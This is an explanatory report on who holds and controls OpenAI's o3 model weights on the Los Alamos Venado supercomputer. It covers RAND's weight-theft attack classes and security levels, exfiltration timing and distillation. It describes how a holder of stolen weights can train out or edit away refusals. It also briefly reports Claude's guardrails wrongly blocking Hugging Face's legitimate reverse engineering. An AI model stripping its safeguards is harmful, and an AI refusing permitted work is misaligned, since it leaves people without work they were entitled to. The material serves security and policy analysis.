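# Custody of frontier AI model weights on government supercomputers

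## What are model weights, and why does it matter who holds them?

Model weights are the numbers a developer gets by training an AI model. They contain almost everything the model has learned, and they are stored in ordinary computer files. Whoever has those files and suitable hardware can run the model. In 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, delivered the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the three US laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons science. The laboratory runs the model on Venado, a government supercomputer on a classified network.

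A company that sells access to a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, normally keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents and gives customers only the model's answers. The customer at Los Alamos got a complete copy of the weights. Much about the arrangement is secret, but there is public information about what a holder can do with a set of weights, and a good deal of public research on how people might steal them.

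### What the numbers do

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Running a model this way is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that over 100 experts helped prepare. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower data, which changes the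 weights again.

Training a frontier model is expensive, and the resulting weights are compact. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organization RAND on protecting frontier models from theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to rebuild such weights has to pay for the computing again, find the data and work out the methods. Someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers the weights fit into, and computing power for inference. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, based on estimates from the GPT-4 period. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and any of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere. RAND also thought a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the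 weights.

### Renting a model and holding one

Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They use it through a chat window or through their own software, which sends requests over the internet to an application programming interface (API). Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The customer never sees the altered model's weights. Other developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, publish the weights of some models for anyone to download. These are usually called open-weight models.

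Unless a user downloads the model, every request runs on a machine that the company controls. The company can charge for the request, log it, filter it or refuse it, and it can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts. It could do so partly because the models run on a closed system that the company oversees. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, the developer has no record of how they use it.

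There are still legitimate reasons to want a copy of the weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that users who run a model on their own machines keep control of sensitive data. That is close to decisive for a weapons laboratory, whose staff may not type classified information into a service on the open internet. A company's safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work. According to CBS News, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to help investigate a hack of its servers by autonomous AI agents from OpenAI, because Claude's guardrails wrongly flagged the company's reverse engineering as an attempted attack.

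A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without touching the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" until the student imitates it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a September 2026 warning from three US agencies that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains that companies may find direct campaigns simple enough to stop, but that the purchase of other people's conversations with a model is much harder to catch. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, since it needs a stronger model to learn from. Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation,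 because the student learns from answers that the company sells to the public.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a copy of the weights can use the model without paying the developer or being monitored, and no one can cut off their access by closing an account. The developer may not even know that the copy exists.

Someone who steals a model's weights can also get around its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters that run as separate software on the company's servers, so a stolen copy comes without them. Others are refusals trained into the model, which a holder of the weights can train out with harmful examples or remove by editing the weights. Developers are working on models that resist this tampering. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI used some of the new techniques in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and that by OpenAI's account even maliciously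 fine-tuned versions stayed below its thresholds for high-risk capability. That is somewhat reassuring for models a company chooses to release, but less so for a stolen frontier model, which is likely to be more capable. Bengio and colleagues also say that it remains hard to test how well any such safeguard would hold up against a real attacker.

A thief can also build on a stolen model. They can fine-tune it for their own purposes or train other models on its outputs, with no limit on the number of queries. They can search it for weaknesses that carry over to similar models still in service, which is much harder without the weights.

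Once weights are public, hosting sites can stop casual users by taking down the copies they know about, but nobody can recall the file from everyone who has saved it. A state that stole weights would presumably keep them to itself, but they would be no easier to recover.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both findings can be true if a leak is not counted as a theft, though in either case the developer loses control of the weights. The short public record is also weak evidence that thefts are rare, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks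 they knew of had never become public.

### How small the object is

Take an illustrative model with one trillion weights, each of which takes up 8 bits. Eight bits make one byte, so the file comes to:

10¹² weights × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits

Over a 1 gigabit per second connection, common in offices, the whole file copies in 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days. Copying time is proportional to file size, so the same model takes twice as long at 16 bits per weight and half as long at 4 bits. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, so these figures do not describe the copy at Los Alamos. However, RAND's statement that frontier models need terabytes of storage suggests that the example's file size is realistic.

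A terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, but RAND counts the size of weights as an advantage for the defender, because stealing terabytes is easier to notice or block than stealing an architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) draws the same contrast between weights and the methods behind a model, some of which can leak in a brief conversation or a glance at someone's screen.

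Copying times are also why some experts want to limit the speed of every line out of the room where weights are kept. A line of 1 megabit per second still carries about 125,000 characters of plain text each second, enough for many people reading answers, but a thief would need three months to copy the weights over it unnoticed. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about the idea. Some thought it an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought it both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on inference that aim to lengthen the time needed for covert copying from minutes and hours to days and years. Neither measure would stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive in their pocket.

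### Five powers

Custody of weights means physically possessing them and having the power to decide who may use, copy, change or delete them. Custody is easier to reason about as five separate powers.

- Possess: have the file on storage that one controls, and so be able to copy it unless something prevents this.
- Run: put questions to the model and get answers.
- Inspect: read the numbers and examine the calculations inside the model.
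- Change: fine-tune the weights, or put a newer version in their place.
- Delete: destroy a copy and, what is harder, be sure that no other copy remains.

The powers to run, change and delete a model can be split between parties. A ChatGPT subscriber can run a model, within usage limits, but has none of the other powers. A customer who fine-tunes through an API can change a model without possessing its weights. A developer that publishes its weights can still do anything it likes with its own copy, but it cannot delete the copies other people hold.

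In confidential computing, a processor works on the weights only inside a sealed area of the chip, so the machine's owner could in principle possess and run a model without being able to read its weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 RAND called the technology nascent and not ready for production. Two years later, it still needed work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security, and they ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

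A contract can also divide the powers, but a party that holds the weights and promises not to fine-tune the model is still able to do so. This matters most in what RAND calls on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model independently, because the developer has given up physical control.

### The network, the gap and the people

A classified network is a government network that carries secret information and admits only cleared users. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. To see any particular information at that level, the person also needs a work-related reason.

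An operating contractor is a private organization that runs a government-owned laboratory under contract. At Los Alamos, the contractor is Triad National Security, LLC, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, oversees it. Saying that "the government holds the weights" is therefore a simplification, because the government owns the machine but the laboratory's staff work for Triad.

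An air gap is the absence of any connection between a network and the outside internet. People use the term loosely, and TechTarget's glossary entry *air gapping* distinguishes three kinds. In a total physical air gap, the system is in its own environment, often with restricted physical access. An isolated system may share a room or even a rack with other machines, but not a network. A logical air gap is much weaker, since the systems share a network and only encryption or access rules separate them. When an organization handles information at two levels of sensitivity, its more sensitive systems are called the high side and the others the low side.

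An air gap removes the gigabit line over which the weights could be copied out in 2.2 hours. A thief then has to carry a copy out or persuade someone else to. *What is air gapping?* mentions more exotic routes, such as demonstrations in which researchers infected a disconnected computer using sound and gathered information from screens and keyboards using reflected radio waves. These demonstrations don't show that anyone could move a terabyte this way. An air gap also prevents the developer from reaching its own model over the internet.

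### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* is the origin of the scale that people in this field still use when they argue about how safe a set of weights is. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and drew up a list of 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used on real systems. The list falls into nine classes:

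- running unauthorized code on the target's machines, for instance through an unpatched flaw
- stealing or guessing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main defenses, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights
- AI-specific attacks, distillation among them
- unusual access to data or networks, including air-gapped networks, wiretaps and stray emissions from equipment
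- physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in
- the supply chain of hardware, software and vendors
- human intelligence: bribes, extortion, or a spy who applies for a job

RAND's experts then rated how feasible each attack was for five grades of attacker. They judged eight of the 38 attacks likely infeasible for the three weaker grades but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Each security level corresponds to one grade of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

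| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some measures that first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs; multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; guarded data centers; tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Access only through restricted interfaces; an insider threat program; two independent layers of security |
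| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output rate; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels offer weaker assurance at the highest level. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, or most of their attempts, but RAND says only that one "could plausibly" claim this at SL5. The levels address insider threats only from SL3 up, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system that has reached only SL2. States also use bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, so a laboratory that is ready for a disgruntled employee is not necessarily ready for one recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

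The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

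Later work still draws on RAND's scale. RAND's report is the first reference in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises security measures based on RAND's recommendations, but only "if and when" its models show proficiency at the threats it has listed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the framework to research secrets, with 44 attack routes and its own five levels. AI companies place themselves at different points on RAND's scale, and some make no public commitment.

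In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. Several SL5 requirements resemble those of a classified facility, including a network with no outside connection, supervised access, and protection equivalent to what the US government demands for its most sensitive Top Secret material. But a weapons laboratory does not necessarily meet SL5. RAND wrote its benchmarks for AI companies to apply to their own systems, and a facility that meets the isolation requirement can still fall short on insiders or suppliers. By RAND's account, strength against one class of attack does not make up for weakness against another. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

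## What was installed at Los Alamos, and what is publicly known about it?

The public record of the installation is thin. It consists of press releases from OpenAI, the laboratory and NNSA, one long article in Vox, and some planning documents for the laboratory's next machines. The sources agree on the outline but differ on some dates and on the name of the model. One of those differences matters for judging how well the weights were protected in their first months on site.

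### The agreement of January 2025

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory had worked together before. The laboratory had described a joint study of whether GPT-4o helped experts with standard biology procedures. It had also helped assess the reasoning abilities of a later model, o1.

OpenAI announced the larger deal on 30 January 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), it did so at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it had signed an agreement with the national laboratories, would work with Microsoft, and would deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI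 also promised that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

Microsoft's role is unclear. OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for computing infrastructure, and Axios wrote that the two companies would deploy the model together. But Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado with NVIDIA's chips, and the machine is in a government laboratory, so it isn't obvious what infrastructure Microsoft had to provide. It may have supplied software for running the model or only given its consent as OpenAI's commercial partner, but both are guesses. The laboratory did not mention Microsoft in its January or August 2025 announcements.

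In a statement the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. OpenAI had left this out of its announcement.

### The briefcases

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Joshua Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Vox, 2 April 2026). Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026.

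The briefcase account comes from one article, written months after the event, and Keating doesn't name his source for it. Vox disclosed that its parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI and said its reporting is independent. The two parties' press releases don't describe how the weights arrived. Still, Keating interviewed the people who run the machine, and weights are compact enough for a courier to carry.

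Vox doesn't explain why OpenAI needed more than one briefcase. The extra ones could have held backup copies, pieces of a single file, or encryption keys kept apart from the drives. It is also unclear who employed the guards and what happened to the drives afterwards. The drives matter because anyone who stole one with readable weights still on it would have the same weights as the supercomputer.

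### Did the weights arrive before the classified network?

On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year". NNSA (2025) published almost the same text that day. Vox dates the move to August. A move in early August would fit the announcement, but people don't usually refer to the current month as "earlier this year".

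If the laboratory moved Venado to the classified network before May, it was already cut off from the internet when the briefcases arrived, so bringing the weights in by courier made sense. If the move happened in August, the o3 weights were on a machine outside the classified network for about three months.

Keating's article points towards August. He wrote that "the system" initially served a wide range of scientific research, and that the decision to move Venado cut off some ongoing projects. But "the system" could mean either ChatGPT on Venado or Venado itself, which had been doing open science since 2024. August seems the likelier date, mainly because Keating gives a month and the laboratory gives only a year. An August date wouldn't mean the weights were exposed over the summer, since laboratories guard their unclassified supercomputers too. Nobody has described the protections Venado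 had before the move.

The sources also describe the model differently. Los Alamos National Laboratory and Vox name o3, while NNSA refers to OpenAI's latest "o-series reasoning models". These descriptions are consistent, since o3 belongs to the o-series. It is unclear whether o3 was the only model installed, because the laboratory's headline uses the plural "models" but its text names only o3.

### Who uses it, and for what

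Staff at all three weapons laboratories use the model. According to Vox, they type questions at their desktop computers, as they would with any chatbot. Demand was overwhelming from the start, and Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". Officials did not let Keating question the model himself.

The laboratories can share the machine while keeping the weights at a single site, because a researcher at Livermore, near San Francisco, needs only the model's answers. That researcher must still reach Venado somehow, which implies a secure link between the laboratories, though none of the announcements describes one. If there is one, the air gap around Venado separates it from the internet but not from other cleared sites hundreds of miles away.

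Los Alamos National Laboratory listed plutonium aging and safeguards against biological threats among the planned uses. Acting NNSA Administrator Teresa Robbins mentioned analyzing diagnostic data and designing experiments. Mike Lang, who heads the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could help find a high explosive less likely to go off when dropped.

After the move, Venado handled nuclear weapons information as well as OpenAI's model weights. This gives the government its own strong reason to guard the machine and gives a foreign intelligence service a second reason to attack it.

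### The machine

Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper Superchips and 920 Grace CPU Superchips, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. A Grace Hopper Superchip joins a general-purpose processor (CPU) to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does the heavy arithmetic in AI. The Grace CPU Superchips contain only CPUs. Vox's figure of about 3,480 superchips is the total of both types.

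Los Alamos National Laboratory described Venado in August 2025 as the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world, and Vox later put it at 22nd. Vox also gives its speed as around 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations per second, which sounds too high for a machine of that rank. The figure is probably for 8-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for language models and faster than the much more precise calculations usually used to rank supercomputers. *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026), a laboratory newsletter about one of Venado's successors, gives each Hopper GPU a speed of 4 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, which comes to about 10.2 exaflops for Venado's 2,560 GPUs.

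The same newsletter gives a Hopper GPU 96 gigabytes of memory, so Venado has in total:

2,560 GPUs × 96 gigabytes = 245,760 gigabytes ≈ 246 terabytes

The illustrative model of one terabyte would fill 11 of these GPUs, not counting the working memory each conversation needs. Venado could therefore load more than 200 copies at once. The number for o3 may be quite different, but Venado clearly has room for a large model and many simultaneous users. "The copy at Los Alamos" may therefore be many copies. Those in working memory disappear when the power goes off, but the files on storage and any backups remain.

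Most sources, including an October announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), date Venado's installation to 2024. The laboratory's July release *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gives the year as 2025, which appears to be an error.

### Which model runs there now

In these sources, o3 is the latest model reported to be on Venado. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has announced the delivery of a newer one, and a Vox article written eleven months after the briefcase delivery mentions no other.

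Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported in August 2026 that government agencies could use GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, a cloud service authorized under FedRAMP, the federal program that vets such services. Agencies using this service do not receive the weights. So either the weapons scientists at Los Alamos are working with a considerably older model than office workers at civilian agencies can use, or the laboratory has received newer weights without telling the public. Both are plausible, because moving new weights onto a classified network takes more effort than updating a website, and the laboratory has no obvious reason to announce each delivery.

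NVIDIA wrote that URSA, a research agent developed at Los Alamos, runs on Venado. Such an agent plans experiments, starts simulations and analyzes the results, with less human direction than a chatbot needs. NVIDIA didn't say which language model URSA uses there, so it could be o3 or another model.

### Mission and Vision

In October 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that HPE and NVIDIA would build two supercomputers to follow Venado, funding permitting. Mission will do only classified work and will replace Crossroads, which runs weapons simulations. Vision will handle unclassified research, including some of the kinds of science displaced from Venado.

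Sources give different dates for Mission and Vision. In October 2025 the laboratory expected both machines to be operating in 2027. Vox wrote in April 2026 that they would debut "this summer", but the laboratory expected only a single server with NVIDIA's new Vera processor that summer, for testing. NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment "in 2027 and 2028". NVIDIA still expects Vision to be operational in 2027, and the laboratory's newsletter spreads Mission's deployment over both years, so NNSA may not mean Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028.

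| Date | Step in the Mission schedule |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | Delivery of Starlight, the part of Mission for running frontier models |
| January to March 2027 | Delivery of early-access and test systems |
| August 2027 | Delivery of a system for checking that software still works |
| September 2027 | Delivery of Ranger and Sandstone, the two remaining parts |
| March 2028 | Start of regular classified work |

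Starlight matters most for the custody of weights. It links 72 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs so that they can share memory. Each GPU has 280 gigabytes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the total of about 20 terabytes is enough for a model far larger than the one-terabyte example. The laboratory evidently expects to hold frontier weights for years. The newsletter does not name the company that will supply them.

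Regular classified work on Starlight starts sixteen months after the machine is delivered. The laboratory hasn't said whether it will load a company's weights during that time, or on what network. If Keating's dates are right, it did so with Venado, which held o3 for about three months before its own move to classified work.

The laboratory designed Sandstone partly to train models with more than 500 billion parameters (weights), so its staff would have the computing power to fine-tune a very large model on weapons data. It is unknown whether OpenAI's terms would let them do this with its model.

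The laboratory has not published a retirement date for Venado. According to Vox, Grider's staff now replace supercomputers after about three to five years, so Venado, which was installed in 2024, would be replaced between about 2027 and 2029. Retiring it will also mean dealing with the storage that held o3.

### Other weights on government machines

There is no public record of a company's frontier weights on a government-owned machine at Livermore or Sandia. Two projects at the weapons laboratories superficially resemble that arrangement.

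In May 2024 Sandia National Laboratories gave its staff SandiaAI Chat, a separate instance of a large language model, according to the lab's *SandiaAI chat*. The Albuquerque Journal reported that it is a walled-off version of ChatGPT on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Sandia controls the data its employees type in, but the model runs in a Microsoft data center.

In the other project, the laboratories trained the weights themselves. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes Chandler, a prototype that Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore built by federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated weights to the others. Software averages the three sets of weights, and each laboratory starts the next round of training from the result. Researchers also tested the training software on Livermore's El Capitan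 supercomputer.

Chandler shows that the three laboratories can transfer weights between sites as routine work, although it is not a commercial frontier model and OpenAI would lose nothing if it were stolen. The laboratories shared its weights under a memorandum of understanding that set rules for the transfers. A similar document for o3, if one exists, would answer many of the questions below.

### What nobody has published

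OpenAI, the laboratory and NNSA have left the following out of their public statements, and Keating's reporting does not supply it:

- The agreement itself, including its license terms, its duration and who signed for the laboratories.
- The price. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $115 million for accelerating nuclear security work through AI, but the line doesn't name a company.
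- Microsoft's role, and whether it has any rights over the copy.
- The size and format of the weights, whether they are encrypted, and who holds the keys.
- The number of copies, counting backups and the drives from the briefcases.
- The exact date of the network move, the classification level of Venado's network, and its links to the other two laboratories.
- The access list: how many people may question the model and, a much more important number for theft, how many administrators can reach the files.
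- What the laboratory logs, and whether anyone at OpenAI sees the logs.
- Whether the laboratory may fine-tune the model or inspect its inner workings.
- Any newer versions that OpenAI has delivered since May 2025.
- Who must tell whom if a copy goes missing.
- The deletion terms: what event would oblige the laboratory to destroy the weights, and what proof OpenAI would get.

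## Who owns and controls the weights once they are on a government machine?

OpenAI probably still owns the o3 model and kept most of the legal rights to it, while the laboratory has most of the practical control over the copy on Venado. The agreement is secret, so nobody outside the deal can confirm this, but federal law settles some of the terms it can contain, and public statements show who runs the machine.

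### Who holds which power

OpenAI has much less documented control over the copy of o3 at Los Alamos than over its own. When it announced the deal, OpenAI said that its support for nuclear security work would come with "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its cleared researchers. That gives the company some say in how the laboratories run the model, but OpenAI didn't specify whether a reviewer can veto a use or only offer an opinion. The company also has some leverage outside any contract, because only it can supply a newer version.

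Microsoft has no documented power over the copy. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI could now offer API access to US national security customers on any company's cloud, which implies that Microsoft's commercial rights had previously restricted such deals. A copy of the weights on a government machine isn't API access, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI wanted Microsoft's consent. If Microsoft supplied software for running the model, its engineers might need to visit to repair it, but there is no public evidence that they do.

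Triad, which runs the laboratory, possesses the copy in the everyday sense. What its staff can do with the copy has to be inferred from how supercomputers work. A system administrator with full rights can normally copy, read, alter or erase a file. Encryption keys held elsewhere or a rule that two people must act together would limit this, but nobody has disclosed whether Venado has either. Triad's administrators therefore probably have the technical ability to exercise all five powers of custody, even if the license forbids some of them.

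NNSA controls the copy through Triad. It pays for the laboratory's weapons work, so it can tell Triad what to use the machine for without any federal official handling the weights. It can also replace Triad, as it replaced the previous operator, Los Alamos National Security, LLC, in 2018. The laboratory's machines and most of its staff stayed then, and the o3 weights would presumably stay if it did so again. If Triad rather than NNSA signed the license, the license would need a term that transfers it to the next operator.

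Scientists at the three laboratories can run the model but probably have about as much control over its weights as a ChatGPT subscriber has. They work for three private employers: Triad at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC at Livermore, and a Honeywell subsidiary at Sandia. A license that covered only Triad's employees would exclude the scientists at the other two sites. The license presumably covers scientists at all three, since OpenAI announced an agreement with "the U.S. National Laboratories".

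### Owning a model and having a license to it

A license is permission to do certain things with property that belongs to someone else. It can limit which machine the property is used on, who uses it, for what purposes and for how long. The government owns Venado and its disks, but that doesn't make it the owner of the information on them.

What OpenAI owns is a harder question than it looks. US copyright protects works with a human author, and a training program, not a person, sets the values of the weights. Whether copyright covers them is unsettled. Trade secret law fits better, because it protects valuable information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to insist on confidentiality. If it handed out o3 without any confidentiality terms, it would risk losing legal protection for every copy, including its own. I would be very surprised

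 if the agreement lacked them.

### The federal rules on commercial software

When OpenAI signed in January 2025, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rulebook for federal agencies, required agencies to acquire commercial software under "licenses customarily provided to the public", as long as those licenses met the government's needs and complied with federal law. Under such a license, the government had "only those rights specified in the license".

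The principle works well for a word processor, but OpenAI doesn't sell o3's weights to the public, so there is no customary license for them. The parties must have written many of the terms themselves.

The FAR also had a standard clause for cases where a vendor's own license might not suit the government. It let the government use the software on the computer for which it was bought, make backups, and modify it, as long as the modified version stayed under the same restrictions. If the o3 agreement contains a similar clause, the laboratory may fine-tune the model. If it instead follows OpenAI's usual commercial terms, it may well forbid fine-tuning.

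It's also debatable whether weights are software. The FAR defined computer software mainly as programs, meaning instructions that cause a computer to perform an operation, and it excluded databases. A file of weights is a long list of numbers that a separate program reads. It contains no instructions, so it seems closer to a database, but the numbers determine nearly everything the program does. The classification matters because the standard clauses give the government different rights in software than in other data. A careful lawyer would avoid the argument by naming the weights in the contract and listing what the laboratory may do with them.

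Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* advises AI companies to sort out such questions before they negotiate. In defense contracting, "data rights" covers privacy as well as the government's rights to use software, technical data and other deliverables. According to the article, these clauses can affect a company's valuation, and the requirements depend on whether the model runs on the customer's machines or the provider's.

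The FAR binds federal agencies, though, and Triad is a private company that buys under procedures the Department of Energy (DOE) approves. The deal may not be a purchase. Laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, in which the laboratory contributes staff and equipment but pays the partner no federal money. The law on those agreements protects trade secrets that the partner brings. That protection would suit OpenAI, but neither side has disclosed what kind of agreement they signed.

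### The data-rights clause in laboratory contracts

DOE has a standard clause on data rights for the contractors that run its laboratories. Under the version for laboratories that also transfer technology to industry, the government owns technical data and software "first produced" in the contractor's work. It also gets unlimited rights in data and software "specifically used" in that work, with exceptions such as restricted computer software, which is software "developed at private expense" that is a trade secret or otherwise confidential.

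OpenAI developed o3 at private expense and keeps its weights secret. If weights count as software, the exception for restricted software applies, and the government doesn't gain unlimited rights just because Triad's staff use the model. To keep this protection, vendors normally have to mark the software with a notice.

Ownership of a fine-tuned model would be much harder to settle. If the laboratory trained o3 further on the results of old nuclear tests, it would have "first produced" the new weights in its work for the government, which suggests that the government owns them. But nearly everything in the weights would come from OpenAI, and nobody could separate the company's part from the government's by inspecting them. OpenAI would have a good claim that the result is still its trade secret. The government might also classify the new weights, which would bar most OpenAI employees from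 seeing them even if the company owned a part.

### What officials may disclose and who may log on

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for "an officer or employee of the United States" to disclose trade secrets learned in official work without legal authorization. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, and loss of the job. An NNSA official who gave o3's weights to one of OpenAI's competitors would be an obvious target for prosecution.

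The Act has three gaps. Triad's administrators, the people best placed to copy the weights, aren't federal employees, so its wording doesn't seem to cover them. They could still be prosecuted under the federal law against stealing trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the theft benefits a foreign government. The Act also concerns disclosure, so it wouldn't stop officials from using the model in a way OpenAI dislikes. Finally, OpenAI couldn't sue under the Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that it gives companies no right to do so. Companies can, however, use general administrative law to challenge an agency's decision to disclose.

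DOE's access rules give the government another form of control. The executive order on classified information requires a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. For nuclear weapons information, DOE has its own clearances, L and Q, and Secret-level weapons data requires Q, the higher one. Federal officials decide who gets a clearance, even when the applicant works for Triad. They also approve a classified computer system before it goes into service.

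These rules apply to OpenAI's staff too. An engineer who helped train o3 can't examine the copy at Los Alamos without the government's permission. OpenAI can choose which of its cleared employees to propose, but the government can turn them down.

### The Genesis Mission order

In November 2025 President Trump ordered DOE to build a shared AI platform for science from its supercomputers, data and models. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), is the closest thing to a public federal policy on how DOE should share models with companies, though it came about ten months after OpenAI's agreement.

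The order directs the Secretary of Energy to do four things for outside partners:

- write standard partnership agreements, including "model-sharing agreements"
- set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialization
- impose "uniform and stringent" rules on partners' access to data, models and computers, covering classification and export controls
- vet the people who seek access to the highest standards

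The second item addresses ownership only of intellectual property "developed under the Mission". OpenAI developed o3 earlier and on its own. The policy would matter more for a model that a company and a laboratory built together, or perhaps for a fine-tuned version of a company's model.

The security provisions mostly protect the government from its partners. Partnerships must "preserve the security of Federal research assets", and the rules on access apply to "non-Federal collaborators". The provisions set no matching standard for how well a laboratory must guard a partner's weights. The trade-secret policy might supply one, and the platform as a whole must meet federal security requirements, but a company would want something more specific in its contract.

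It would certainly need that contract, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. It sets deadlines for several other tasks but not for the partnership policies. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) adds that the order can't itself provide new funding or legal authority. The order tells DOE to write rules about ownership but doesn't itself change who owns anything.

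### The contract clauses of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, produced three versions of an AI clause in 2026. The most contentious issue was how far vendors could restrict the government's use of their models.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. A vendor would therefore have had to switch off filters that enforced its own policies, but could have left in place any refusals trained into the weights.

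GSA narrowed its proposed license after industry objected. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June draft, describes a license limited to the purposes and scope of work in the contract but still irrevocable for the duration of that work. Venable called the new terms much improved, but warned that government contractors' automatic right to use the model could cause problems.

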